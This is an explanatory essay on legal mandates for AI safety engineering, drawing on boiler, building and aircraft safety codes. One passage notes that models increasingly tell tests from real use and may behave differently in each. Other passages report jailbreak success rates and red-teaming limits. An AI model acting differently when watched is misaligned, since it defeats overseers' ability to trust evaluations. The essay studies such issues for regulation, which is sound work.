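# Legal mandates for AI safety engineering: whether the law can require stress tests and safety margins for AI systems

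## What safety margins, stress tests and legal mandates are

A legal mandate for safety engineering is a rule, enforced by penalties, that requires a product's maker to build in spare strength or to show in a test that the product holds up. Building codes, aircraft regulations and car safety standards all contain such rules. Whether lawmakers can or should write them for artificial intelligence is a newer question, and much of the difficulty lies in what the rules would have to measure.

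A safety margin for a beam is easy to write into law because load and strength have standard units. A building code can set the weight that an office floor must carry per square metre, add a safety factor, and leave an engineer to check the beam against the result. A similar rule for an AI model would need equivalents of load, strength and collapse. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a form for such a rule. A public authority would set a maximum probability of failure for a defined range of inputs, and statistical tests would have to show that the model stays below it. To use an invented figure, the rule might allow the model to fail no more than once in 100,000 uses within that range. Levy and Perl find no major AI framework that sets such a number or prescribes a method for checking it.

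### Margin, test and guarantee

A safety margin is the required gap between the conditions that designers expect a system to meet and the conditions at which it fails or becomes unacceptably dangerous. When written as a ratio, such as strength divided by expected load, it is called a factor of safety. A crane hook that lifts one tonne in service and breaks at five has a factor of five. Engineers also use "factor of safety" for the minimum ratio that a law or standard imposes, which for aircraft structures is usually 1.5. The spare strength allows for things designers cannot know precisely, such as heavier loads than they forecast, flaws in the steel, wear and misuse. Some margins are physical distances. Air traffic rules keep aircraft about ten kilometres apart horizontally or 300 metres vertically, according to *Basic safety requirements for AI risk management*, an opinion post from the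 GPT-4 period on the AI policy site of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation.

A stress test checks how something performs under conditions harsher than normal use. An engineer who pulls on a hook until it snaps learns its strength, while one who stops at 1.5 tonnes with the hook intact learns only that its strength is at least that much. The usual stress test for AI is adversarial testing, or red-teaming, in which testers try to make the system behave dangerously.

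A guarantee covers every case within a system's stated operating conditions. The OECD post calls a system "boundable" if its makers can promise that its probability of failure will not exceed a set level, or that it will fail only within predictable limits. The post gives the example that nobody can predict how fast a given person runs, but anyone can promise that the speed will stay under 100 kilometres an hour.

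Safety margins, stress tests and legal mandates can each exist without the others. An engineer can calculate a bridge's margin without loading the bridge to collapse, and an AI company can attack its own model for months even though no law sets a margin for it. A passed test supports a guarantee only if some theory connects the tested case to the untested ones. Engineers have such a theory for steel, so they know that a sound beam that holds ten tonnes will also hold eight. Nobody has a comparable theory for language models, under which a milder request is always a safer one. Levy and Perl cite experiments in which small changes in syntax moved leading models between refusing and complying with harmful requests at rates of 5 to 20 percent. A model's refusal of one wording is therefore decent evidence that it will refuse another, but much weaker evidence than a ten-tonne test gives that a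 beam will hold eight tonnes.

AI developers already use the engineering term "safety margin". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5.5 announces a "temporarily wider safety margin against jailbreaks", which are prompts that get around a model's restrictions. The card's summary gives no figure for the margin's width, but it indicates that the wider margin leads Anthropic's filters to wrongly flag some harmless requests. Anthropic is keeping the wider margin while it works to reduce these errors.

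### What a frontier model is and how developers test it

Programmers write a conventional program's instructions line by line, whereas large AI models learn from examples, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Developers feed the examples to a neural network, which is made of layers of simple processing units joined by adjustable connections. Whenever the network makes a mistake, an algorithm alters the strengths of those connections, called weights. This first stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, developers reward outputs they want and penalise those they do not. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that during this stage models learn to write code, solve science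 problems and behave as harmless assistants. The finished model contains no written rule against helping with nerve agents. Any tendency to refuse is encoded in the weights, and developers mostly learn how strong it is by testing the model.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models, but a legal definition has to be more precise than that. California's Senate Bill 53 (2025) first defines a foundation model as one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many distinct tasks. A foundation model counts as a frontier model if its training, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, used more than 10^26 computing operations. The law places heavier duties on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. The European Union's AI Act uses a lower threshold, 10^25 operations, for the models on which it places extra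 duties.

Computing power is attractive as a criterion because a developer can count it before anyone has tested the model. But it is a proxy, and it may be becoming less reliable. Kaplan reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations. In *backslashN's Shortform*, LessWrong user backslashN (2026) relays a clarification that this figure includes reinforcement learning, which would make it comparable with California's count. If so, some models that led the field on release fall outside California's definition of a frontier model. To keep the definition current, the legislature requires a state department to recommend updates every year, starting by January 2027.

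Before releasing a model, developers test it on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks, and evaluate it for dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into computers. Red teams then look for failures that the fixed tasks miss. Developers publish the results in a system card. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), for instance, covers biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, the model's capacity to improve AI, and safeguards. Some of the work starts much earlier. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes isolating models in closed environments during research, then testing and monitoring their behaviour when staff use them internally, and finally the protections for public release.

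Some of these tests yield numbers that a rule could use. The testing company Gray Swan measures how often an attack breaks a model's safeguards within one attempt. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives rates of 1.4 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 percent for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon on attempts to get help with chemical weapons. Even low rates can add up over repeated attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. That passes one half at the 50th attempt for the lower rate and at the 12th for the higher one. This is only an illustration, because real attempts are not independent. Attackers learn, and some requests may never get through. To turn a failure rate per attempt into a safety margin, someone must first decide how many attempts to expect and how much harm one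 success would do.

The results of an AI stress test may also be unreliable. Bengio and colleagues report that a red team's results can depend on its members, its instructions, the number of attack rounds and the model's access to tools, and they warn that finding no risks does not show that the risks are low. Models have also become better at distinguishing a test from real use and may behave differently in the two, whereas a beam behaves the same way in the laboratory and in a building.

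Even a perfect measurement of risk would not settle what counts as a pass. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), established fields typically use explicit methods to decide how much risk is tolerable, while frontier AI companies mostly set capability thresholds, which are levels of performance that trigger extra safeguards. Many companies also consider marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds over some baseline. This approach has a precedent in European transport regulation, which requires that a new system bring no more risk than the existing state of the art. AI developers, however, have no common baseline. They variously use human performance, their own previous model or a competitor's model. Using competitors' models would let every company pass while the whole field became more dangerous.

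### Design, performance and management rules

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) provides the standard classification of safety rules, based on whether the government steps in at the planning, acting or output stage of a company's work. A management rule requires the company to plan for its risks and document them, but lets it choose the measures. A design rule specifies how a company must build or do something. A performance rule sets the result and lets the company choose how to achieve it.

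Plants beside a railway can catch fire or block the view along the track. A design rule might require the railway to mow the verge twice a year with a stated type of machine. A performance rule would set only the required state of the verge. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2003) gives a loose version of such a rule, in which the vegetation "does not become a fire hazard or obstruct visibility", and a tight one, in which it "remains at least three feet away" from the track. Those three feet are a safety margin that an inspector can measure. Under a management rule, the railway would survey its line for fire risk, write a plan, choose its own measures, keep records and revise the plan when it failed.

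The same three kinds of rule could apply to an AI model that might help someone make a chemical weapon. A design rule could require the developer to remove certain texts from the training data or install a specified type of filter. A performance rule could cap the success rate of attacks in a prescribed test at, say, 1 percent. A management rule could require the developer to write down how it assesses and reduces the danger, and then to follow that document. Senate Bill 53 consists mostly of management rules. Large developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it, but they define the risk thresholds themselves.

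Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead point out that performance rules work only where a regulator can specify, measure and monitor performance. Management rules suit cases where companies differ widely and outsiders struggle to observe the results. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, argue that AI is such a case, because its designs, uses and possible harms are too varied and change too fast for uniform tests. To support management rules, they cite lower toxic air pollution in American states that required companies to plan for prevention, and fewer food-borne illnesses after food producers had to plan for safety. As exceptions, they suggest that an AI-assisted braking system in a car could face the same test as any other braking system, and that a regulator might require a chatbot to offer a crisis hotline to a user who asks how to harm themselves.

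The argument is strong against using one test for everything a general-purpose model might do, but weaker against a test for a single, well-described hazard. Gray Swan has scored 54 models on the same chemical-weapons measure, which shows that uniform measurement is possible for that hazard, but not how well the score predicts real harm.

### Who checks, and when

Someone has to check compliance with any of these rules. Under self-certification, the maker declares that the product meets the rule, and the regulator checks afterwards. In an independent audit, a body outside the company does the checking, even if the company pays it. Under prior approval, the product can't go on sale until an authority has accepted the evidence. This is called type approval for vehicles and licensing in AI bills.

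Regulators can check compliance with the same kind of rule in different ways. American meat and poultry plants work under a management rule, and Coglianese and Lazer note that the plants need no advance approval for their safety plans, though inspectors can later review a plan and find it in violation. Coglianese and Crum would allow a stricter version for riskier AI, in which the regulator approves the developer's plan. Outside checking can also be voluntary. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes the company's plan to host evaluators from several organisations, who would verify its safety practices with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. As of early 2026, Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for validating, before release, a developer's own decision that a risk is acceptable.

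An auditor or authority also needs the evidence in a usable form, such as a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965 and describes their later spread to healthcare, high-rise buildings and cars that use machine learning.

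Legislatures seldom write test procedures. They rely on technical standards, which are detailed specifications that usually come from private or semi-public bodies, such as ISO 26262 for the safety of electronic systems in cars. A law can copy a standard's text or refer to a particular edition, which makes the standard as binding as if the legislature had written it. A law can also set a broad duty and accept compliance with the standard as one way of meeting it. Senate Bill 53 does something close to this for incident reports. A state office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document, and a developer can satisfy the state's reporting duty by declaring that it will follow that document and then doing so. If it breaks the federal terms, it violates the state law. For safety standards in general, the bill only requires a developer to describe how it approaches incorporating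 them. To require more than a description, a legislature would need a standard that specifies a test.

All of these rules apply before anyone gets hurt, whereas liability applies afterwards, when an injured person sues and a court decides whether the company must pay. No regulator has to choose a number in advance, and the threat of damages gives companies a reason to take care. But liability requires a victim who can prove the cause and a defendant who can pay, so it is poorly suited to a catastrophe whose damages exceed the company's assets. The two systems also affect each other. Levy and Perl expect an official failure probability to directly affect civil liability, presumably because a court could hold a developer to it. The law firm Latham & Watkins observes in *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* that Senate Bill 53 works through policies and reporting and imposes no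 such downstream liability on developers.

### Lawful, measurable, worth the cost

Whether the law can require stress tests and safety margins for AI involves three questions that call for different evidence. The first is whether the rule is lawful, which depends on whether the body issuing it has the power to do so and whether a constitution or other higher law prevents it. The second is whether anyone can measure compliance, which depends on the state of testing and on whether regulators can describe the operating conditions of a general-purpose model at all. The third is whether the rule prevents enough harm to justify the delay, testing fees, refusals of harmless requests and loss of useful products it causes. The answers can differ for the same rule. For example, a legislature may have full power to impose a failure limit that no laboratory can verify, so nobody could show that a company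 had met its legal duty.

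## Required strength in boilers, bridges and buildings

### Steamboat boilers

The first federal safety regulation in the United States dealt with exploding steamboat boilers, which by one historian's estimate killed about 3,270 people between 1816 and 1848. For much of that time engineers did not know why boilers burst. Many believed that water in an overheated boiler broke down into hydrogen and oxygen, and that the hydrogen exploded. After an explosion on the *Helen McGregor* killed about 60 people near Memphis in 1830, the Treasury paid the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts, to investigate. Its researchers blew up test boilers in a quarry, disproved the hydrogen theory and showed that a boiler could burst without any sudden rise in pressure. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) tells this history and measures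 the effect of the two federal acts that followed.

In April 1838 the steamboat *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati and killed 151 people. That July the U.S. Congress passed *An Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers* on steam vessels. Federal judges appointed inspectors, who examined each boiler every six months and certified whether in their opinion it was "sound and fit for use". The act prescribed no test and relied more on liability after an explosion. Courts would presume the owner negligent until the owner showed otherwise, and crew members whose negligence killed someone faced up to ten years' hard labour. Neither the inspections nor the liability rules worked well, as Langlois and colleagues describe. Boat owners paid the inspectors five dollars a visit, and many inspections were perfunctory or fraudulent. Few victims sued, partly because many owners were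 too poor to pay damages.

Congress amended the act in 1852 to add numerical requirements for boiler strength. Inspectors, who now worked for the government, had to test each boiler once a year by filling it with water and pumping it to a pressure above its working pressure. For high-pressure boilers, the test pressure was 1.5 times the working pressure (a ratio of 165 to 110). The act also fixed a reference design. A new boiler 42 inches across, built of the best iron plate at least a quarter of an inch thick, could work at up to 110 pounds per square inch, and inspectors had to rate every other high-pressure boiler by its strength relative to that one. A passenger steamer could not get its licence without satisfactory evidence of compliance, so the act required prior approval.

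Langlois and colleagues estimated explosions per million person-miles on the western rivers from 1825 to 1860. The 1838 act had no detectable effect. After the 1852 act, the rate was about 65 percent lower than their model would otherwise predict. But steamboats had already been getting safer as builders improved pumps, gauges and boiler heads. Projecting the earlier pattern forward gives an expected 0.0095 explosions per million person-miles in 1853, compared with an actual rate of 0.0022. By 1860 the expected rate had fallen to 0.0037, while the actual rate was still 0.0022. The law therefore partly sped up an improvement that was already under way. The 1852 act also licensed engineers and required safety valves and stamped iron, so 36 years of data can't isolate the effect of the pressure test, although Langlois and colleagues think it mattered most. They suggest that federal research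 on boilers may have saved more lives than either act.

### The Brockton explosion and the first ASME code

The steamboat acts did not cover boilers on land. In the early 1900s, 300 to 400 boilers exploded each year, killing 400 to 500 people, according to *A Century as a Jurisdiction*, a history of boiler regulation by Cook, an engineer at California's pressure vessel unit. In March 1905 a boiler exploded at the Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. The building collapsed and burned, and 58 people died. J.F. Ahern's *History of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code* (2015) quotes a manager from the insurer Hartford Steam Boiler, who saw no carelessness in how the boiler was handled and blamed a defect "impossible to discover". If he was right, better inspection would not have saved the factory, and the boiler would have needed enough spare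 strength to hold despite the hidden flaw.

Massachusetts set up a five-man Board of Boiler Rules. Manufacturers objected to "needless government interference", but in 1907 the legislature passed an act on the operation and inspection of steam boilers, and the board published its rules in 1908, according to *140 Years and Counting* by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), a private professional body. The first draft was about three pages long. ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam* mentions pressure limits, such as 25 pounds per square inch for cast-iron systems, and guidelines for plugs and rivets.

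Ohio, Michigan and other states then wrote their own codes, so a boiler built for one state might be illegal in another. ASME formed a committee in 1911 to write a common code. ASME's president, who proposed the project, also ran a boiler company, and ASME appointed a former member of the Massachusetts board as the committee's chairman. The first edition came out in 1915 and had 114 small pages.

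The code requires both a design margin and a pressure test. For the design margin, the designer divides the tensile strength of the steel (the stress at which a sample breaks) by a factor fixed in the code. This gives the highest stress that the steam may put on the boiler's wall. In a thin cylinder, that stress is roughly the pressure times the radius, divided by the wall's thickness. If the steel breaks at 480 megapascals and the factor is 4, the allowed stress is 120 megapascals. A boiler with a radius of one metre and a pressure of 1.2 megapascals then needs a wall 10 millimetres thick. The real calculation adds corrections for joints and other details.

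The finished boiler then undergoes a pressure test. In the 2021 edition, the test pressure for power boilers is at least 1.5 times the maximum working pressure, the same ratio that Congress chose in 1852. *Equivalent Safety Evaluation of the 2021 Edition*, a study from Oak Ridge National Laboratory (Lower, Oland and Rose, 2022), gives the ratio as 1.3 for ordinary pressure vessels and about 1.25 for vessels under alternative rules that call for more analysis.

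The pressure test stops well short of the design margin. A boiler with a safety factor of 3.5 against breaking is never tested at 3.5 times its working pressure, because that would ruin sound boilers as well as defective ones. The code caps the stress during the test at 90 percent of the yield strength, the stress at which steel starts to deform permanently. A test at 1.5 times the working pressure can catch a bad weld or a plate that is much too thin. For the rest of the margin, the owner relies on calculation and on tests of steel samples.

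### How the margin shrank

The code's factor for new boilers started at 5. State rules for boilers already in use varied more, as a table in Cook's history shows. In 1917 California accepted 4.5 for fairly new boilers with a lap seam, where the edges of the plates overlap and can hide cracks. It required 5.5 if such a boiler was over 20 years old or of unknown age. Massachusetts required 8 if it was second-hand. Inspectors generally wanted more spare strength in boilers they knew less about.

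By the 1950s the factor was 4, and in July 1999 it fell to 3.5. The Welding Research Council's *Evaluation of Design Margins for Section VIII, Div. 1 and 2* (1998) makes the case for that cut. It reviews burst tests, failure records, materials, and welding and inspection methods, and compares the ASME code with foreign ones. A summary in The Hendrix Group Reporter's *Adjusting the Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code* (2000) credits 50 years of progress in steelmaking, welding, finding flaws without cutting the metal open, and understanding how cracks spread. Lower factors save steel. The boiler in the example above needs a 12.5-millimetre wall with a factor of 5, but only 8.75 millimetres with a factor of 3.5. Some vessels under the alternative rules now have a factor of only 2.4.

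The Indiana Rules Board foresaw that owners of old vessels would use the higher permitted stresses to justify raising the pressure or keeping walls that had worn thin, and it refused to allow this. The board had good reason, since changing the code does not strengthen the steel in an old vessel.

These factors depend partly on how thoroughly the parts are checked, so they do not rank the parts by safety. Course notes on MIT OpenCourseWare compare a factor of 3 for nuclear components with a factor of 5 for heating boilers. A leak in a reactor is worse than a leak in a basement, but the code requires fewer quality checks on heating boilers and requires thicker metal to compensate.

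The factor also doesn't give the exact margin of any particular vessel. Lower and colleagues point out that the code contains no method for calculating the pressure at which a vessel will burst. The factor of 2.4 also has to cover uncertainties in loads, welding and shape that engineers find hard to quantify. In the 1970s researchers at the University of Kansas had to burst vessels to find the actual margins. The vessels were built to the alternative rules, which then used a factor of 3, and the calculated margins were close to it, between about 2.8 and 3.2 depending on the steel.

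### Load and resistance factors

The main load on a boiler is the pressure inside it, which a valve can limit. A building has several major loads, and some are much easier to predict than others. The dead load, which is the weight of the structure itself, hardly changes after construction. The live load, which includes people, furniture and other things the occupants bring in, changes every day. A single factor of safety applies the same margin to both. Modern American structural codes instead use load and resistance factor design, which applies a separate factor to each kind of load and another to the structure's strength.

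Take a steel floor beam. Engineers measure how hard a load bends a beam by its bending moment, which is force multiplied by distance. Suppose the dead load produces a moment of 100 kilonewton-metres and the live load a moment of 150, for an expected total of 250. The usual rule multiplies the dead load by 1.2 and the live load by 1.6:

1.2 × 100 + 1.6 × 150 = 360

The beam may also be weaker than its nominal strength, because steel and dimensions vary. The rule therefore multiplies the nominal strength by a resistance factor of 0.9. The beam needs a nominal strength of 360 ÷ 0.9 = 400, or 1.6 times the expected load.

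If the total load stays at 250 but the dead load is 200 and the live load is 50, as under a heavy concrete roof that few people visit, the factored load is 1.2 × 200 + 1.6 × 50 = 320, and the required strength is about 356. The ratio of required strength to total load drops from 1.6 to 1.42 because more of the load is predictable.

### The reliability index

The committees that write structural codes use probability to help choose these factors. They treat both strength and load as uncertain, each with a mean and a variance (the average squared distance from the mean). A beam's spare strength is its strength minus its load, and the beam fails if this falls below zero.

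The mean of the spare strength is the mean strength minus the mean load. If strength and load vary independently of each other, the variance of the spare strength is the sum of their variances, because uncertainty in either one adds to the uncertainty in the difference. The square root of that sum is the standard deviation of the spare strength. Dividing the mean by the standard deviation gives the reliability index, usually written β:

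β = (mean strength − mean load) ÷ √(variance of strength + variance of load)

The index, β, is the number of standard deviations between the average outcome and failure. If strength and load both follow normal distributions (bell curves), so does the spare strength, and the probability of failure is the area under its curve more than β standard deviations below the mean.

Suppose the strength of the beam above has a mean of 400 and a standard deviation of 32, and the heaviest load it will meet in 50 years has a mean of 250 and a standard deviation of 24. The variances, 1,024 and 576, add up to 1,600, whose square root is 40, so β = (400 − 250) ÷ 40 = 3.75. A table of the normal distribution gives a failure probability of about 0.00009, or one in 11,000, over the 50 years.

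The Eurocodes, Europe's common structural standards, recommend a reliability index of at least 3.8 over 50 years for ordinary buildings such as homes and offices, which corresponds to a failure probability of about one in 14,000. For buildings whose collapse would have very serious consequences, such as concert halls, the target is 4.3, or roughly one in 117,000. For farm buildings that people seldom enter, it is 3.3, or about one in 2,000. Aviation regulators also set failure probabilities for aircraft systems.

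The ratio of strength to load means little without data on how much each varies. Suppose the live load's true standard deviation was 48, not the 24 the engineers had estimated. The beam's mean strength would still be 1.6 times the expected load, but β would fall to 2.6 and the failure probability would rise about fiftyfold, to about one in 215.

Designers of ordinary buildings rarely calculate β. Committees calculate it in advance for many typical beams and columns, then adjust the load and resistance factors until most of the designs are near the target. The engineer only has to multiply the loads by 1.2 and 1.6. A figure such as one in 14,000 comes from the far ends of assumed curves, where data are thin, and nobody confirms it by counting collapses. It also leaves out mistakes such as a missing bolt. The Eurocode treats its failure probabilities as notional values for setting factors and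 comparing designs, and they need not match real rates of collapse.

### A failure outside the calculation

Structural engineers can work this way because they have measured the things that go into the formula. They have weather records, surveys of what people put on floors, and results from steel mills that pull samples apart. They also have a list of the ways a structure can fail, built up largely from past accidents. For boilers and pressure vessels, Lower and colleagues list permanent stretching, brittle fracture, slow creep at high temperature, fatigue from repeated loading, corrosion and several others. These can need different margins. The code's rules for fatigue allow for twenty times the expected number of load cycles or twice the stress. The code sets no mandatory allowance for corrosion and leaves the matter to users and designers, who know what the vessel will contain. The list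 of ways an AI model can fail is far less settled, and so is what would count as its load and strength.

The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State collapsed because the list of forces its designers considered was incomplete. They had checked it against the weight of traffic and the steady sideways push of wind. The bridge opened in July 1940 with a main span of 853 metres and an unusually narrow, shallow deck, with solid steel girders 2.4 metres deep along the sides. On 7 November, in a wind of about 68 kilometres an hour, the deck began to twist from side to side, and after about an hour the main span fell into the water. The federal board of engineers that investigated found that the bridge could safely resist all the static forces designers usually considered, including much stronger wind.

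The bridge broke because of what engineers call flutter, not the steady push of the wind. As the deck twisted, it changed the airflow around it, and the changing air pressure pushed the deck further in the direction it was already moving. Above a certain wind speed, each twist took more energy from the wind than the structure could lose through friction, so the movement grew until parts tore. A beam with a larger factor of safety against steady wind might still have fluttered, since flutter depends on the deck's shape and its resistance to twisting.

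Wind had already damaged or destroyed several suspension bridges in the nineteenth century, and the Tacoma deck had moved up and down in waves since its construction. The bridge authority had hired a professor at the University of Washington to study a model, and he was still working on remedies when the bridge fell. The replacement, which opened in 1950, had a wider deck and deep open trusses that let the wind through. Designers of long bridges now test models in wind tunnels and show that flutter would begin only at a wind speed well above any they expect at the site. Engineers therefore have a measurable load and a safety margin for flutter, but they developed them only after a bridge had collapsed.

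### Who answers for compliance

In the United States, a licensed engineer signs and seals the structural drawings for most large buildings. The local building department reviews them before it issues a permit. Its inspectors visit during construction, and nobody may move in until the department issues a certificate of occupancy. The engineer remains responsible despite the department's approval. After two walkways in a Kansas City hotel fell in 1981 and killed 114 people, investigators found that the connections holding them up were far weaker than the city's code required. Missouri revoked the licences of two of the engineers. The code's margin had been adequate, but nobody had properly checked that the connections met it.

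State licensing laws generally hold engineers to the standard of a reasonably prudent engineer. *The Engineer's Dilemma* (Naser, 2025) cites cases in which courts also made design professionals answerable to people who were not their clients. In one 2014 case, California's highest court ruled that the principal architects of a residential building owe a duty of care to its future homeowners.

Boilers have a different chain of checks. A manufacturer needs a certificate from ASME before it may put the society's mark on a boiler, and must show that it runs a quality control system. Private insurers do much of the later inspection. Cook explains that under California's 1917 rules, an insurance company's inspection replaced the state's own if the inspector held a state certificate of competency. Insurers have a better reason to be strict than the inspectors of 1838 had, because they have to pay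 when a boiler bursts.

ASME cannot enforce its boiler code, which has no legal force until a government adopts it. California's orders made the 1914 edition part of the state's rules and reprinted the whole text. By 1925 the state referred to the newer edition instead and sold copies of the main volume for $1.30 plus postage. Following a model from Wisconsin, the legislature had passed a broad statute and told a commission to issue the standards, with advice from manufacturers, insurers, unions and boiler users. The legislature did not write or vote on the details itself.

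Boiler makers in the West opposed the ASME code because they expected eastern firms to take over the market once every state had the same rules. According to Cook, California's largest manufacturer built more boilers in the three years after adoption than in the previous ten, and about 30 percent more cheaply. The shared standard seems to have helped this western firm, though one company's results are weak evidence about the cost of regulation. ASME says 49 states and every Canadian province have since adopted parts of the code by law.

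Private committees revise their codes every few years, and laws that cite the old editions must then be updated. The Wisconsin Department of Safety and Professional Services, for example, has proposed replacing the old editions in its rules with new ones. A legislature could avoid these updates by adopting in advance whatever the committee publishes next, but that would delegate its power to a private body, which many state constitutions restrict. Old editions can therefore stay in force for a long time. Federal pipeline rules still referred to the 2007 edition of the boiler code when Lower and colleagues compared it with the 2021 edition for the Department of Transportation. Another federal transport rule has incorporated the 1943 edition of ASME's *Code for Unfired Pressure Vessels*.

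### Machine learning in structural codes

Engineers have begun to use machine learning to predict how structures behave and to suggest designs. Naser, a structural engineer, finds no explicit provisions for machine learning in the main building codes. Engineers who rely on it can't cite the code if something goes wrong, so some firms don't use it for critical work.

Section 104.11 of the International Building Code, a privately written model code that most American states and cities have adopted in some form, lets a building official approve an alternative design or method that is at least equivalent to what the code prescribes. Fire engineers already use such provisions to justify designs with computer simulations of how smoke and flames spread. Naser also draws a parallel with finite element analysis, which uses software to divide a structure into small pieces and calculate the stresses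 in it. The method was once novel, but courts now regard it as ordinary practice.

The difficulty is showing equivalence. Naser proposes that an engineer first notify the regulator of the intended use and its level of risk. The engineer would then submit a validation dossier that compares the model's predictions with standard test cases, conventional simulations or physical measurements, and explains any large discrepancy. Independent experts would review the dossier, which could be approved, approved with conditions or rejected. A code might also add a partial safety factor for the model's own uncertainty, much as it now multiplies a live load by 1.6, but none of these measures is law yet.

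The engineer would remain responsible. In Naser's example, a model produces a column with less than the mandatory safety factor. An engineer who approves it is likely to be liable, however the model arrived at the design. This rule is workable because someone can check the column without understanding the model. The loads and the strength of the steel don't depend on who or what proposed the dimensions, so a conventional calculation will show whether the column is strong enough. The check is harder where engineers turn to machine learning because they have no good conventional calculation. In those cases, agreement on standard test cases is weaker evidence about an unusual structure.

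Naser would also require fresh approval after a significant change to the model's architecture, after training on data that differ materially from the original set, or after engineers find a structural defect and trace it to the algorithm. A steel beam stays much the same after its inspection, but a developer can retrain a model on new data at any time.

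## Required strength tests and failure rates in aircraft

Aircraft designers have less freedom than boiler makers to use thicker metal when they are unsure of its strength, because every extra kilogram increases fuel use or reduces payload. US rules for large aeroplanes therefore combine a small factor of safety, 1.5, with detailed requirements for the loads, calculations and tests behind it. For hydraulics, electronics and other systems, the rules limit how often a dangerous failure may occur. For software, regulators mostly look at how the developers wrote and checked it. Airlines can't fly a new design until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) or its foreign counterpart has approved it by issuing a type certificate.

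### Limit load and ultimate load

The strength rules in part 25 of title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations start from the limit load, the greatest load expected in service. Designers calculate it from the gusts, manoeuvres and landings that the rules specify. In a pull-up, for example, a large airliner generally has to withstand at least 2.5 times the force of gravity. Section 25.303 requires designers to multiply the limit load by a safety factor of 1.5, unless another rule provides otherwise. The result is the ultimate load, which in this example corresponds to 3.75 times the force of gravity.

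FAA's *Strength and deformation* (2010) sets separate requirements for limit load and ultimate load. Up to limit load, the structure may bend, but it must not suffer harmful permanent deformation or bend enough to interfere with safe operation. At ultimate load, the structure may bend permanently, but section 25.305 requires it to last at least three seconds without failing.

The 1.5 factor of safety did not come from a formula. *The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft*, by Zipay, Modlin and Larsen, describes a nominal factor of 2 in the early 1920s, when engineers could not yet predict the loads on wings and tails accurately. The US Army Air Corps introduced 1.5 in 1930, at first only for tails, and made it a formal design requirement in 1934. By then, aeroplanes with an implied factor of about 1.5 were already flying safely.

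The safety factor covers less than many engineers assume. Zipay and his co-authors, who worked on spacecraft structures at NASA, write that it is for occasional loads above the limit, the extra bending that such loads cause, and parts that are slightly thinner than the analysts assumed but still within manufacturing tolerance. It is not meant to cover mistakes in the calculations, poor design, weak material or misdrilled holes, which material tests and quality control have to deal with. The early boiler codes, by contrast, required extra thickness partly to make up for flaws that inspectors could not find.

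Aircraft sometimes exceed their limit loads. In 1966 a Boeing 707 broke up near Mount Fuji in a gust that investigators judged considerably above its design limit. In 1985 a Boeing 747 fell about 30,000 feet in under two and a half minutes after an engine lost power and the crew became disoriented. The people on board experienced up to five times the force of gravity, but the pilots recovered and landed. The load on a wing depends on the aeroplane's weight as well as its acceleration, so the acceleration alone doesn't show exactly how far the 747 exceeded its limit load.

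### Proof by calculation and test

Section 25.307 requires the manufacturer to show compliance for every critical loading condition. The manufacturer may rely on calculation alone only if experience has shown the method to be reliable for that kind of structure. Otherwise, it must run tests to load levels "sufficient to verify structural behavior" up to the required loads (current wording in CustomsMobile's *Proof of structure*). The FAA's *Harmonization of Airworthiness Standards*, which proposed this wording, explained that a sufficient test could in some cases stop below ultimate load.

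Testing every case would be impractical because different parts of an aeroplane have different worst cases, and a test to ultimate load often leaves the specimen permanently bent. The FAA's *Proof of Structure* (2014) therefore ties the amount of testing to how new the structure is. A new type of structure normally needs tests to both limit and ultimate load. If a manufacturer makes an existing aeroplane heavier and thickens some parts to match, but keeps the same materials and layout, the original tests may be enough. Computer models of complex structures count as reliable only once full-scale tests have validated them.

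The physical test thus mainly checks the calculation, which covers the many cases that nobody tests. AI developers can run far more tests than an aircraft manufacturer can, but they have no comparable theory to cover the untested cases.

### The Airbus A380 wing

In February 2006 Airbus broke the wing of a full-scale A380 test airframe in Toulouse. The airframe had already passed its limit load tests, and engineers were raising the load towards the required 1.5 times the limit. According to FlightGlobal's *Airbus A380 test wing breaks just below ultimate load target*, the wing bent by 7.4 metres and then broke between its two engines at 1.45 to 1.5 times limit load. It therefore fell short by at most 3.3 percent.

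Airbus's head of engineering, Alain Garcia, said the company's computer model had already shown that the wing had no strength to spare at ultimate load, because Airbus had been trying to save weight. He took the test result as evidence that the model was accurate. The broken wing came from the first set built, and Airbus had since refined the design. Garcia expected "essentially no modifications" to production aircraft, but Kingsley-Jones, an editor at Flight International, later reported that Airbus was strengthening wings it had already built, including those of the first A380 for Singapore Airlines, and redesigning the components for later wings.

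Airbus used the test result to calibrate its model, then relied on the calibrated model to show that production wings would be strong enough, without breaking a second wing. Noël Forgeard, co-chief executive of its parent company, told reporters that Airbus had "enough elements to prove that the wing is good", Flight International reported. According to Airbus, the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) reviewed its analysis and approved this approach. EASA's *Agency certifies worlds largest airliner A380* records that the agency issued the type certificate that December and that the FAA validated it for the US market at the same time.

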